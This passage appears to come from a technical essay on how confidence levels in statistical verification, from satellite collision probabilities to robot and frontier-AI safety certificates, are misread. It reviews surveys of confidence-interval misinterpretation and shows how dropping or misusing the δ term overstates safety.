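The theorem on its own is less alarming than its name suggests. Its proof uses the false statement that the quantity lies outside a tiny interval around its true value, and nobody would base a decision on whether a robot's collision probability lies outside one such interval. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the mere existence of such statements is not an immediate concern. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the theorem is "obvious"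 in a sense, and that statisticians have largely not taken it seriously for this reason.

Martin responds by identifying affected statements that matter. He proves that, with normal errors and a flat prior, a false statement gets too much probability if it places the unknown outside a convex region with the truth on its edge. "The objects will miss each other" has this form, because it places their separation outside a disc. In his example, the true distance and the standard deviation of the error are both 1. The false statement that the distance exceeds 1 gets more than 60% posterior probability, whatever the measurement.

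Carmichael and Williams found severe cases among quantities that combine several unknowns non-linearly. In one, the quantity was the product of two unknowns, each observed once. The true product was 10, yet the interval from 4 to 16 got a posterior probability of 50% or less in almost every simulated data set.

### Does a better prior solve it?

A flat prior over an infinite plane gives infinitely more weight to the area outside any disc than to the disc. Elkantassi and Davison say that using this prior amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. They consider dilution natural for an estimate made from noisy data, rather than a paradox.

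Balch and colleagues allow in a footnote for a prior that matches how often each separation really occurs. Even with such a prior, an operator may fail to detect collisions. Suppose passing points are spread evenly over a disc 5 km in radius, the combined radius is 10 metres and the tracking error is 400 metres. Four encounters in a million are then collisions. The collision probability p is accurate, in that about one in 10,000 encounters with a p of 0.01% ends in a collision. But p never exceeds 0.031%, so an operator using a threshold of 0.044% detects none of the collisions.

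Whether that is acceptable depends on the operator's aim. Hejduk and colleagues compare a low p from poor data to the low chance that two cars are side by side when all we know is that both are somewhere in a large car park. They add that satellites already face about 95% of potential collisions without warning, because the debris is too small to track. In their view, an operator needs positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite. This is a reasonable policy for limiting manoeuvres, but it does not make a low p evidence that a particular encounter is safe.

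The evidence on whether the flat prior matches real frequencies is mixed. Morris and colleagues added up the collision probabilities for two satellites and compared the totals with a model of debris traffic. If the prior were too optimistic, the totals should have been too low, but one was about equal to the model's figure and the other was much higher. They also tried to estimate a prior from the Hubble telescope's encounters, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Part of the difficulty is that very close passes matter most and are the rarest in the data.

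### The exchange over confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the Bayesian calculation misleads here but argue that a confidence distribution avoids the problem. Such a distribution looks like a posterior, but it is constructed so that every limit read from it has the right coverage. The confidence that the miss distance is at most d is the probability of getting an estimate at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were d.

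One simulation used two objects that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the noise grew, the posterior probability of no collision rose. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to no collision in only about 5% of data sets, whatever the noise level. For an estimated distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence in a collision is 22%, whereas the posterior probability is about 5%.

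Cunen and colleagues concluded that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this holds only for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is more than 2". They set the true distance to 2 and tested the false statement that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5. The confidence distribution usually gave this statement a value close to 1. They accepted that satellite operators need only one-sided statements. Cunen and colleagues' solution therefore works for satellites, but their general claim goes too far.

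### What follows for a learned transition model

Balch and colleagues do not discuss learned transition models, so applying their argument to such models is an inference. Using a uniform prior for a single collision probability causes little trouble, because the posterior's upper limits almost match the confidence bounds.

Posterior probabilities are more likely to mislead when a model has many states. Suppose a manoeuvre can end in any of K cells of a map, one of which is a collision. A Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1 gives the collision probability a Beta(1, K − 1) prior, so although it looks neutral, dividing the safe area into more cells makes the robot seem safer. The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound with δ = 5% divided over the K outcomes.

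| Outcomes K | Probability of "below 0.3%" before any run | After 100 clean runs | Upper confidence bound after 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 26% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 26% | 45% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 96.3% | 10.1% |

A robot that collides in 0.5% of runs completes 100 without a collision 61% of the time. After those 100 runs, a developer using 1,000 cells would be more than 96% sure of a false claim. The confidence bound, by contrast, becomes more conservative as the number of cells grows. With a uniform prior on the collision probability itself, the developer would be 26% sure of the claim, however finely they divided the safe area. That fix is easy for one manoeuvre, but a mission's failure probability can depend non-linearly on thousands of transition probabilities, and a prior that looks harmless for each of them can still imply high confidence about the mission.

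Coverage and posterior probability therefore protect against different errors. A posterior that includes the engineer's knowledge of the brakes would give little or no probability to a set that a valid confidence procedure can return. But for a particular unsafe robot, a posterior can give a false safety claim a high probability on most of the robot's logs. A coverage guarantee rules this out.

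## Evidence that researchers misread confidence statements

Confusing coverage with posterior probability matters because people often don't know which of the two "with 95% confidence" means. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys, run since the 1960s, of how well people understand statistical results. About 12 of them, with more than 5,700 participants, dealt with confidence intervals. One of the most common mistakes was taking a 95% interval to have a 95% probability of containing the true value.

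### Six false statements about one interval

In the best-known survey, *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The first-year students had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, while the master's students had studied it for much of the previous three years. The team went from office to office to reach researchers in Groningen and Amsterdam, and almost nobody refused.

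The questionnaire describes a professor who runs an experiment and reports a 95% confidence interval for the mean from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents had to mark six statements true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. Respondents were told that all, several or none of the statements might be correct. All six were false. The table paraphrases the statements and gives the share of each group that marked each one true.

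| Statement | First-year students | Master students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The chance that the true mean is exactly 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The "null hypothesis" of a true mean of 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean has a 95% probability of being in the range 0.1 to 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
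| One can be 95% confident that the true mean is in the range 0.1 to 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| If we repeated the experiment over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The fourth statement, which 59% of the researchers accepted, treats the confidence level as the probability that the interval obtained contains the true mean. The sixth reverses the definition of the confidence level, in which the intervals change between repetitions while the true mean stays fixed.

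On average, first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements, master students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3 of the 118 researchers with usable answers rejected all six. Respondents rated their own statistical experience from 1 to 10, and among researchers this rating had almost no correlation with the number of statements accepted (0.04). With a sample this small, a modest correlation in either direction remains possible, and people sometimes misjudge their own expertise.

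### Mathematicians and engineers

*Beyond psychology* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,479 students and researchers from many fields in China to find out whether psychologists are unusually bad at reading confidence intervals. The survey used four false statements about an interval, including the fourth and sixth from the Dutch questionnaire. About half of the respondents saw an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and the others saw one from −0.1 to 0.4, which includes zero. The table gives the results for the two versions in that order.

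| Field of degree | Respondents | Accepted "95% probability that the true mean lies between…" | Accepted "95% of the time the true mean falls between…" | At least one error in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 105 / 98 | 33% / 33% | 48% / 53% | 88% / 85% |
| Engineering and agronomy | 72 / 79 | 53% / 54% | 56% / 49% | 93% / 92% |
| Psychology | 125 / 147 | 66% / 69% | 54% / 48% | 94% / 89% |
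| All fields | 759 / 720 | 56% / 58% | 55% / 53% | 94% / 91% |

People with degrees in mathematics or statistics were much less likely to accept the statement about probability, although a third still did. They did little better than others on the statement about repetitions. Engineers were close to the average on both.

Across the two versions, 93% of respondents made at least one error about confidence intervals. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the four statements would make at least one error 94% of the time, so this figure carries little information, and the error rates for individual statements are more useful.

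Respondents also rated how sure they were of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was above 3.8 for every statement. These averages combine right and wrong answers, and for some statements the people who answered correctly were surer. But more than half of the answers to some statements were wrong, so many people must have been fairly sure of a wrong answer.

The sample was not representative. Lyu and colleagues recruited participants through science and statistics accounts on the messaging service WeChat, and 2,727 of the 4,206 people who started the survey did not finish it. The researchers think their figures may understate the problem, since unpaid volunteers for a statistics survey are probably more interested in the subject than their peers.

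### Other mistakes with intervals

Some surveys often cited as evidence for this misreading test a different mistake. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a survey in which 473 authors of journal articles adjusted a figure until two means with error bars looked just significantly different. Many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. Those misconceptions concern comparing two intervals, and someone could have them while knowing exactly what a confidence level is.

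*Crossing the null does not mean “no effect”* (Agarwal) reports a survey of 109 internal medicine physicians in Canada in early 2025. When the best estimate showed a benefit or harm but the interval included zero effect, only 13% to 18% recognised that there was an effect. Most took the inclusion of zero as evidence that the treatment did nothing. After a log with no collisions, the confidence set for a robot's collision probability always includes zero, and a developer could make the same mistake by taking this as evidence that the robot never collides.

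Researchers also commonly overestimate how often a repeated study's result will fall inside the first study's confidence interval. Lytsy and colleagues describe research in which published scientists tended to believe that about 95% of future means would fall inside the first study's 95% interval, but the average is 83.4%. Both estimates have sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either one. The first study's interval therefore extends only 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard errors of the difference to each side, and a normal variable falls within 1.39 standard deviations of its mean about 83.4% of the time. Under these conditions, a developer who repeats a test should expect the new estimate to fall outside the old interval about one time in six, even if the system has not changed.

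### Objections to the questionnaire

The Dutch questionnaire has three weaknesses that could make the misreading look more common than it is.

Since all the statements were false, every "true" answer counted as a mistake. Someone who tends to agree with plausible-sounding statements would get a bad score whatever they knew about statistics, and would have scored well if all the statements had been correct.

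Respondents also had no way to say that they didn't know. This matters most for the first-year students, who hadn't been taught the topic. Their average of 3.51 mainly reflects how often people tick "true" when they are guessing. Two groups can get the same score for different reasons, so this average can't show that researchers know as little as beginners.

The last weakness is that respondents may have taken "probability" in Miller and Ulrich's sense, as describing a claim drawn at random. That reading fails when there are other grounds for judging the interval, but the questionnaire gave none. It left out the study's topic, sample and statistical model, so respondents knew far less than a developer who has the log and knows the robot. Someone might accept the fourth statement about an anonymous professor's interval and still reject a similar statement about a robot with bad brakes.

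This excuse holds only partly, because respondents had to judge whether each statement followed logically from the result, and a 95% probability for the interval obtained does not follow without a further assumption. The excuse also doesn't apply to the sixth statement, which explicitly describes repeating the experiment while the limits stay at 0.1 and 0.4. However, that statement looks so much like the correct definition that a hurried reader could confuse them.

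### A replication with correct statements added

A Spanish team repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in psychology, adding two statements it considered correct. One was that the claim that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being true. The other was that the data are compatible with a true mean in that range.

First-year students accepted the original and the added statements about equally often, as they would if they were guessing. Lytsy and colleagues report that about 50% to 80% of them accepted each of the original false statements. The master students somewhat favored the added statements.

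After the master's students finished, the team asked them to mark any answers they would have skipped if allowed. Of the 144 still in the room, about one in eight marked all eight answers, and only about one in ten marked none. Guessing was therefore a problem in the original design, even among students who had taken a course in statistical inference.

Removing the marked answers did not eliminate the misreading. The master students accepted every statement, including the original six, more often in the answers they stood by. The Spanish team argued that knowledgeable students had read the ambiguous statements in a way that made them true, and concluded that the Dutch survey had exaggerated the problem. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals*, saw the results as very similar to the original ones and as further evidence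 of widespread misunderstanding.

The two teams disagree mainly because they mark the answers differently. The first added statement applies the 95% to a claim with fixed limits, as Miller and Ulrich's reading does. If that reading is wrong, students who accepted the statement made the mistake the survey was meant to measure, and the replication has only one correct statement, which is vaguely worded. The replication shows convincingly that many respondents guessed, but not that the others understand confidence levels.

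### How common the misreading is

Some of the 59% of researchers who accepted the fourth statement may have guessed. If researchers who guessed said "true" 58% of the time, as the first-year students did, and a fifth of the researchers guessed, then roughly 0.59 − 0.2 × 0.58, or 47%, of all researchers accepted the statement because they believed it. If half of them guessed, the figure is 30%. In both cases, about 60% of the researchers who did not guess accepted it. More guessing would mean that fewer researchers hold the mistaken view and more have no view at all, but neither group can interpret a confidence statement reliably.

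The answers also suggest that few respondents had thought the view through. If there is a 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the probability that it is greater than 0 must be at least 95%. Yet 59% of the researchers accepted the first claim and only 38% accepted the second, so at least a fifth accepted the first but rejected the second, which follows from it. They may have recognised familiar wording without having a definite probability in mind.

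Some surveys avoided the all-false format by asking about intervals within a broader statistics test. In those that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, medical residents and nursing teachers in the United States answered between about 12% and 46% of the interval questions correctly. Some of these questions were about significance, so the scores don't measure how common this misreading is. The review also found mistakes by the survey writers. Some surveys had no correct option, and others marked a wrong answer as correct.

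When asked directly in the surveys, more than half of trained psychologists and about half of people with engineering degrees accepted the mistaken claim that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the truth. Training in mathematics or statistics seems to help, but a third of people with that training accepted the claim too. The surveys don't show how many of these people would act on the mistake, because no question required them to make a decision or combine the interval with other knowledge.

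### What students learn from textbooks

Many people may have learned the misreading in class. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers examined 23 introductory statistics textbooks, chosen from those used at Dutch faculties of behavioural and social sciences and those publishers named as most popular. They looked at the first explicit definition of a confidence interval in each book and any definition in a summary list.

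Fourteen of the 23 books applied the confidence level to a particular interval, and ten described the values inside an interval as likely or plausible. Twenty-one contained at least one of these mistakes. Only four gave a correct definition, and at least two of those four also contained one of the mistakes.

One example is Andy Field's popular *Discovering Statistics Using IBM SPSS Statistics*, which defines the interval as a range believed to contain the true value with a certain probability, such as 95%. David Howell, another author in the sample, wrote that he had "worried and fussed" over the meaning of a calculated interval through seven editions of each of two books.

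The count included as mistakes sentences such as "we are 95% confident that this interval includes the parameter", which many teachers regard as the proper way to avoid the word "probability". Some of the fourteen books may have said nothing worse. But the phrase does little to prevent the misreading. In the Dutch survey, 55% of researchers accepted the version with "95% confident" and 59% accepted the version with "95% probability", so many of them probably saw little difference between the two.

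Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) offer a more sympathetic explanation in *Statistical Tests, P-values, Confidence Intervals, and Power*, a guide to common misinterpretations. They write that no interpretation of these concepts is "at once simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof". Correct use requires an attention to detail that tries working scientists' patience, so they use short definitions that are wrong. Textbook authors have the same problem, because the correct definition of a confidence interval describes a procedure, while students want to know what they can say about the numbers in front of them.

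Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers recommend that teachers start with the philosophy behind the method and contrast confidence intervals with credible intervals. They also suggest discussing the procedure as well as the interval, for example by showing several results side by side. They did not test whether this works. Their sample didn't include books written for engineering or computer science courses, so it provides little evidence about what engineers learn.

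### Conformal prediction in medicine

Machine-learning researchers have documented a similar misreading of conformal prediction, whose guarantee is an average over the cases used to set the method up and the new cases it is applied to. A hospital could use it to turn a model's diagnosis into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one 90% of the time. The doctor wants to know how likely the set is to contain a particular patient's diagnosis, but the guarantee doesn't give that probability.

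Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers occasionally describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They cite Banerji and colleagues (2023) and Garcia-Galindo and colleagues (2023) as examples. They compare this to the mistake in the Dutch survey, since in both cases someone applies an average success rate to one particular set. They did not count how many papers do this, so their examples show that the misreading appears in published papers but not how often.

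Someone who makes this mistake overlooks two kinds of variation. The first is between types of case. Suppose a robot's conformal limits hold in 98% of runs on dry floors and 58% of runs on wet floors, and that four out of five runs are on dry floors. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%, which is the stated level. But an operator who relies on the 90% on a wet floor will find that the limits fail in 42% of runs, rather than the expected 10%. Wet floors are easy to recognise, so they are the equivalent of relevant subsets for confidence intervals.

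The second kind of variation is between calibration sets, the past cases that determine the limits. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) showed its effect using images of colon tissue. The researchers trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue, calibrated it many times with different small sets of images, and measured how often the resulting predictions contained the right type. With ten images per calibration, the average met the 90% target, but 19% of the calibrations gave predictions that contained the right type less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, almost none did.

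The 19% is close to the theoretical value of 19.7%. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the method uses the largest of the ten scores as its limit. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85^10.

A hospital would normally calibrate a model once and then use it for many patients. Kladny and colleagues call it natural to presume that the model will reach its stated coverage for these patients, but the guarantee would apply in that way only if the hospital repeatedly recalibrated with fresh cases. They warn that this presumption could give clinicians an unjustified sense of safety. Their experiment measures how much the mistake could mislead a clinician, but they did not survey clinicians, so it doesn't show how many make it.

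### Language models

People increasingly ask language models to explain technical documents, so a model that misreads confidence levels could pass the mistake on to many readers. Recent studies only come close to testing this.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 language models 90 questions from four statistics exams, ranging from high school to doctoral level. The models answered between 55% and 78% of the 73 multiple-choice questions correctly. On seven of the questions, an average of at least a quarter of the models' explanations was about interpreting confidence intervals, but the paper gives no separate score for these questions. The overall scores are also a poor guide to statistical understanding, because about a third of the multiple-choice questions depended on an image and a few needed the result of an earlier question that the model had not been shown.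 Most of the tests took place before mid-May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tests the ranges that models give at a stated confidence level when estimating quantities to within an order of magnitude. The ranges contained the right answer less often than the stated level, and coverage often stopped rising when the models were asked for more confidence. This is a failure of calibration. A model, like a person, could give ranges that are too narrow and still explain correctly what a confidence level means.

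The paper also uses the term "confidence intervals" loosely for these ranges. A model that estimates a quantity from what it learned in training hasn't drawn a random sample or applied a formula with guaranteed coverage. Its range is closer to a statement of belief, and the test compares the stated confidence with the share of ranges that contain the true value. A reader who sees "95% confidence" used this way and then sees it in a verification report could easily assume it means the same thing in both.

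### The missing survey of verification engineers

None of the 55 studies that Lytsy and colleagues list surveyed verification engineers or people who read safety claims about AI systems. The participants were mostly psychologists, doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses, students and journal authors. The review covers studies found up to August 2025 and excludes surveys of the general public, so a more recent study or one of lay readers could exist. The closest evidence comes from the 151 people with engineering or agronomy degrees in the Chinese survey, and nothing suggests that they worked on verification.

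Verification engineers could do better or worse than that group. Some of the theorems they use state explicitly that the probability is over the drawing of the samples, which should help, but others leave this out. Managers, regulators and customers may see only a summary of the result.

A better survey could use the certificate for a thousand clean runs. All respondents would see the log and the statement that the collision probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Half would also learn that the brakes alone cause a collision in at least 0.4% of runs. Everyone would then give the probability that the certificate is true or answer "cannot be determined from this information". Respondents who know about the brakes should answer zero. If any of them answered 95%, the mistake could not be blamed on the ambiguity of "probability" or a lack of other information.

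## How the misreading inflates the safety claimed for an AI system

In the certificate for a thousand clean runs, ε is 2.96% for a mission of ten manoeuvres and δ is 5%. Someone who takes this δ to mean that the model is 95% likely to be correct may drop the 5% as a small remaining doubt or use it in a calculation where it doesn't belong.

### Leaving out δ

People easily shorten "With 95% confidence, the mission's collision probability is at most 2.96%" to "the collision probability is at most 2.96%". The shorter claim means very little, because a developer can lower the bound ε just by accepting less confidence (a larger δ). The table shows four claims that the same clean log would support, depending on the confidence level the developer chose before testing.

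| Confidence level | ε for a mission of ten manoeuvres | Bound over log and mission together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 99.9% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The 50% claim looks more than four times as good as the 95% claim if we compare only ε, even though the robot and the test are the same.

The last column combines the two numbers. Suppose a developer puts a policy into service only if the verifier's worst-case figure for it is at most ε. Let m be the probability of drawing a log whose confidence set misses the true model, so m ≤ δ. If the set contains the true model, the mission ends in a collision with probability at most ε. If it doesn't, the worst assumption is that a collision is certain. Hence

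Pr_log and mission( collision ) ≤ m + (1 − m)·ε ≤ δ + (1 − δ)·ε.

The last step holds because a larger m can only raise the total. With δ = 5% and ε = 2.96%, the result is 7.8%, more than two and a half times the 2.96% that people quote when they forget δ.

A sharper bound applies if the developer fixes both the policy and the pass-or-fail test in advance, as in the thousand-run example. The robot then has a single true collision probability per mission, q. If q is at most ε, the chance of passing the test and then colliding is at most ε, however easy the test is to pass. If q is above ε, the robot passes with probability at most δ, so the chance of passing and then colliding is at most δ. Therefore

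Pr_log and mission( certified and collision ) ≤ max(δ, ε),

which is 5% here. The argument doesn't work when the verifier chooses the policy from the log, because different logs can then lead to policies with different collision probabilities.

The two numbers also accumulate differently over repeated missions. Every mission brings a new chance of a collision, but the developer draws the log only once. Over ten missions, ε grows to 26% and the combined bound to 0.05 + 0.95 × 26%, or about 30%. Someone who treated the 7.8% as a new risk on each mission would get 56%.

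### How the qualifier disappears

Prajapat and colleagues are unusually open about leaving δ out of their text. In their method, a drone or racing car learns its own dynamics while driving, and it uses only policies that are safe for every model in the current confidence set and every disturbance within a known limit. If the set always contains the true dynamics, the vehicle never breaks a safety constraint. In effect ε is zero, so δ is the only number left in the guarantee, and omitting it turns the guarantee into a claim of absolute safety.

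Their main theorem states that the vehicle is safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The summary just below it describes the vehicle as safe at all times without repeating the probability. For simplicity, they also omit the probability from the intermediate lemmas and propositions in the appendix, and they say so there. The omission is mathematically sound because all these results rely on the same event, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Anyone who reads the appendix from the start will know about this convention, but a lemma copied into a safety report would look unconditional.

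*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) presents a method for finding controllers and testing them in simulation. Its abstract gives the certificate in full: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a scenario that violates the requirements is at most ε. The introduction omits both numbers and claims that the controller for a simulated humanoid guarantees that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". The certificate doesn't support this claim, because it allows falls in up to a share ε of scenarios and is based on a sample of scenarios that could have been unrepresentative. The humanoid exists only in a simulator, so nobody is at risk.

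A third kind of slip gives δ the meaning of ε. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that designers of learning algorithms should guarantee

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns for data D, and g is positive if that solution behaves unacceptably. They explain clearly that the condition determines which algorithms are acceptable, not which solutions. Yet they also describe δ as the maximum admissible probability of the undesirable behaviour. In their diabetes example, the algorithm adjusts a patient's insulin doses, and a treatment is unacceptable if it makes dangerously low blood sugar more common than before. With δ = 5%, at most 5% of data sets lead to such a treatment. A patient who took the 5% as the chance of low blood sugar on a given day would be wrong, because δ places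 no limit on that chance.

### The error rate among certified systems

People who see a certificate usually want to know what share of certified systems are unsafe. The 5% is instead the highest share of unsafe systems that can pass the test.

Suppose a company tests many robot designs and certifies those that complete a thousand runs without a collision. If safe designs collide in 0.01% of runs and unsafe ones in 0.4%, a safe design passes 90.5% of the time and an unsafe one 1.8% (0.996^1000). The fraction of certified designs that are unsafe then depends on how many of the candidates are unsafe.

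| Unsafe share of candidates | Candidates certified | Unsafe share of certified systems | δ/Pr(certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.2% | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 10.7% | 15.3% | 46.8% |
| 99% | 2.7% | 66.5% | above 100% |

In the last row, 990 of the 1,000 candidate designs are unsafe, and about 18 of those pass the test. About nine of the ten safe designs also pass. About two thirds of the certificates are therefore false, even though the test performs at its stated confidence level.

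The last column is a general limit. Each unsafe system has a probability of at most δ of being certified, so the probability that a randomly chosen candidate is both unsafe and certified is also at most δ. Dividing by the share of candidates that pass gives

Pr( unsafe | certified ) = Pr( unsafe and certified ) / Pr( certified ) ≤ δ / Pr( certified ).

A developer can apply this limit using the pass rate, without knowing how many candidates are unsafe. If nearly all candidates pass, the share of certificates that are false can't be much above δ. If fewer than 5% of candidates pass a test with δ = 5%, the limit exceeds 100%, so every certificate could be false.

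In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured this effect. Their method selects recorded runs of simulated robots as training data for a new controller. It checks a random sample of 200 runs and certifies the selection only if it can show, with δ = 10%, that at most a quarter of the selected runs are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming knew which runs were unsafe because the data came from a benchmark. They redrew the sample 2,000 times for each task and for each of three trained versions of the scoring model.

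| Task | Samples leading to a certificate | Samples leading to a false certificate | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | almost 100% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

In every test, at most 7.8% of samples produced a false certificate, below the promised limit of 10%. But all the certificates for PointGoal2 and Ant were false, because none of the selections the method could certify there met the target. Haroon and Fleming state that their guarantee limits the chance that the method issues a certificate and is wrong, not the chance that it is wrong once it has issued one.

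A developer with only one sample has to estimate the pass rate before using the limit δ/Pr(certified). Haroon and Fleming tried a cautious estimate from the same 200 runs. The resulting limit was correct for all 24 combinations of task and scoring model in which at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate, but for only one of the other 16. When certificates were rare, the method overestimated the pass rate by a factor of three to thirteen, so its limit on the error rate was too low where errors were most common.

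They also computed a posterior probability that the certified selection was too unsafe. It averaged 4%, while the real error rate averaged 43%. The second average gives a combination with a single certificate as much weight as one with hundreds. Pooling all the certificates in their results gives a posterior probability of roughly 3% and an error rate of roughly 9%, which is still a threefold gap. They explain that the method issues a certificate precisely when the sample looks cleaner than the data it came from. A posterior whose prior matched the real mix of tasks would already allow for this. In the robot example, with a prior that 90% of designs are unsafe, the posterior probability that a certified design is unsafe is 15.3%, the same as the error rate among certified designs.

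Some guarantees are worded as if they limited this error rate. The theorem that Curcio and colleagues rely on states that if the test finds no counterexample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the failure probability is at most ε. Read literally, this describes systems that have passed. But if a fixed unsafe controller passes, its failure probability is certainly above ε. A sampling test can guarantee only that an unsafe controller passes with probability at most δ.

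The difference matters for methods that search for a controller that passes a test. Curcio and colleagues' program proposes a controller, tests it, uses the counterexamples to improve it, and repeats this until one passes. If every candidate collided in 0.4% of runs and faced the thousand-run test, 38 attempts would give an even chance that at least one got a certificate. The developer can prevent this by choosing a δ that covers all the attempts, but the δ of the final test alone does not account for the earlier ones.

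### Many certificates

A company that verifies many systems can expect some of its confidence sets to miss the truth, even without any search. Among 200 sets at the 95% level, the expected number of misses is at most 200 × 5%, or ten. If the logs are independent and the level is exact, the chance that all 200 sets are right is 0.95^200, or about 0.004%. Someone who reads each set as "almost certainly right" may assume the same of a claim that depends on all of them.

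Whether the errors are independent affects how they are grouped, but not their expected number. A company might put 200 copies of one robot or software agent into service on the basis of a single log. Their certificates are then either all correct or all wrong. The expected number of wrong certificates is still at most ten, but in the worst case there is a 5% chance that all 200 are wrong. Seeing no problems in other companies' products is therefore little reassurance about these copies.

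The limit of ten applies to sets from all logs, including logs that led to no certificate, so it doesn't apply to 200 certificates left after the failures are removed. If 90% of candidate designs are unsafe, as in the middle row of the first table on error rates, about 31 of the 200 certificates are false. If 99% are unsafe, about 133 are false.

Claiming with 95% confidence that all 200 certificates are right requires δ = 0.025% for each. Each robot would then have to complete 2,761 collision-free runs, instead of 998, to show that its collision probability is below 0.3%.

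### Confidence levels in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Developers of advanced AI have begun to consider such arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how much confidence these arguments can support. Following Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, they treat confidence as a degree of belief in a claim and express it as a probability.

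Their worked example is part of an argument about cyberattacks. It claims that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on seven components: three claims supported by evidence, and four assumptions that link the evidence and the claims. If all seven must hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply. If p is the probability of each component, an overall probability of 95% requires

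p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence. For an overall confidence of 95% across seven components, the confidence p in each must satisfy 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, which gives p = 99.29%. Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence would be extremely hard to justify for any of these components. With more modest illustrative values for the evidence and assumptions, multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding the doubts gave zero.

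Both methods need the probability of each claim given the evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities with a panel of language models. The 95% figure in a verification report is a coverage level, but a developer who already has the report might misread it as the probability of the claim given the evidence and enter it instead.

Suppose one of a safety case's seven components is the claim that the robot's collision probability is below 0.3%, and the other six each have a probability of 99.9%. Entering 95% for the robot gives an overall figure of 94.4%. If the robot came from a population in which 90% of designs are unsafe, the correct probability for its component is 84.7%, which lowers the overall figure to 84.2%. If 99% are unsafe, the overall figure is 33.3%. If the engineer knows that the brakes cause more collisions than the certificate allows, the overall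 figure is zero. If only half of the designs are unsafe, the correct overall figure is 97.4%, so the safety case's 94.4% is slightly too low.

If a developer plans to build seven 95% confidence sets from seven independent logs, multiplying their coverage levels shows that all seven will contain the truth with probability at least 0.95⁷, or 69.8%. Without independence, the union bound gives at least 65%. Both figures are coverage levels for the plan as a whole, and they don't become degrees of belief in the final claim once the logs are collected. Multiplying either figure by an expert's 90% belief in some other component therefore gives a number that can't be interpreted as a success rate or a degree of belief.

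Barrett and colleagues illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster. If one in twenty of the forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong, and the record is a good guide to the future, the forecaster can be "95% confident" in a new prediction of sun. This is reasonable, but unlike a confidence level, this 95% is the share of sun predictions that were right, which corresponds to the share of certified systems that are safe. The robot developer's 95% measures how often an unsafe robot would fail the test, like how often the forecaster avoids predicting sun on days that turn out cloudy. In a very cloudy place, a forecaster could do well by that measure and still be wrong most of the times they predict sun.

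Another weakness is that the safeguards may not be independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget may be responsible for spotting attacks, updating the safety case and shutting the model down. Verification results drawn from the same log are not independent either, since an unrepresentative log can make all of them wrong at once.

### When the misreading understates safety

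Misreading a confidence level can also make a system look less safe than it is. Someone who believes the robot's model has a 5% probability of being wrong, and assumes a wrong model means a collision, will calculate a 7.8% chance of a collision on the next mission. For the thousand-run certificate, that estimate is almost certainly too high.

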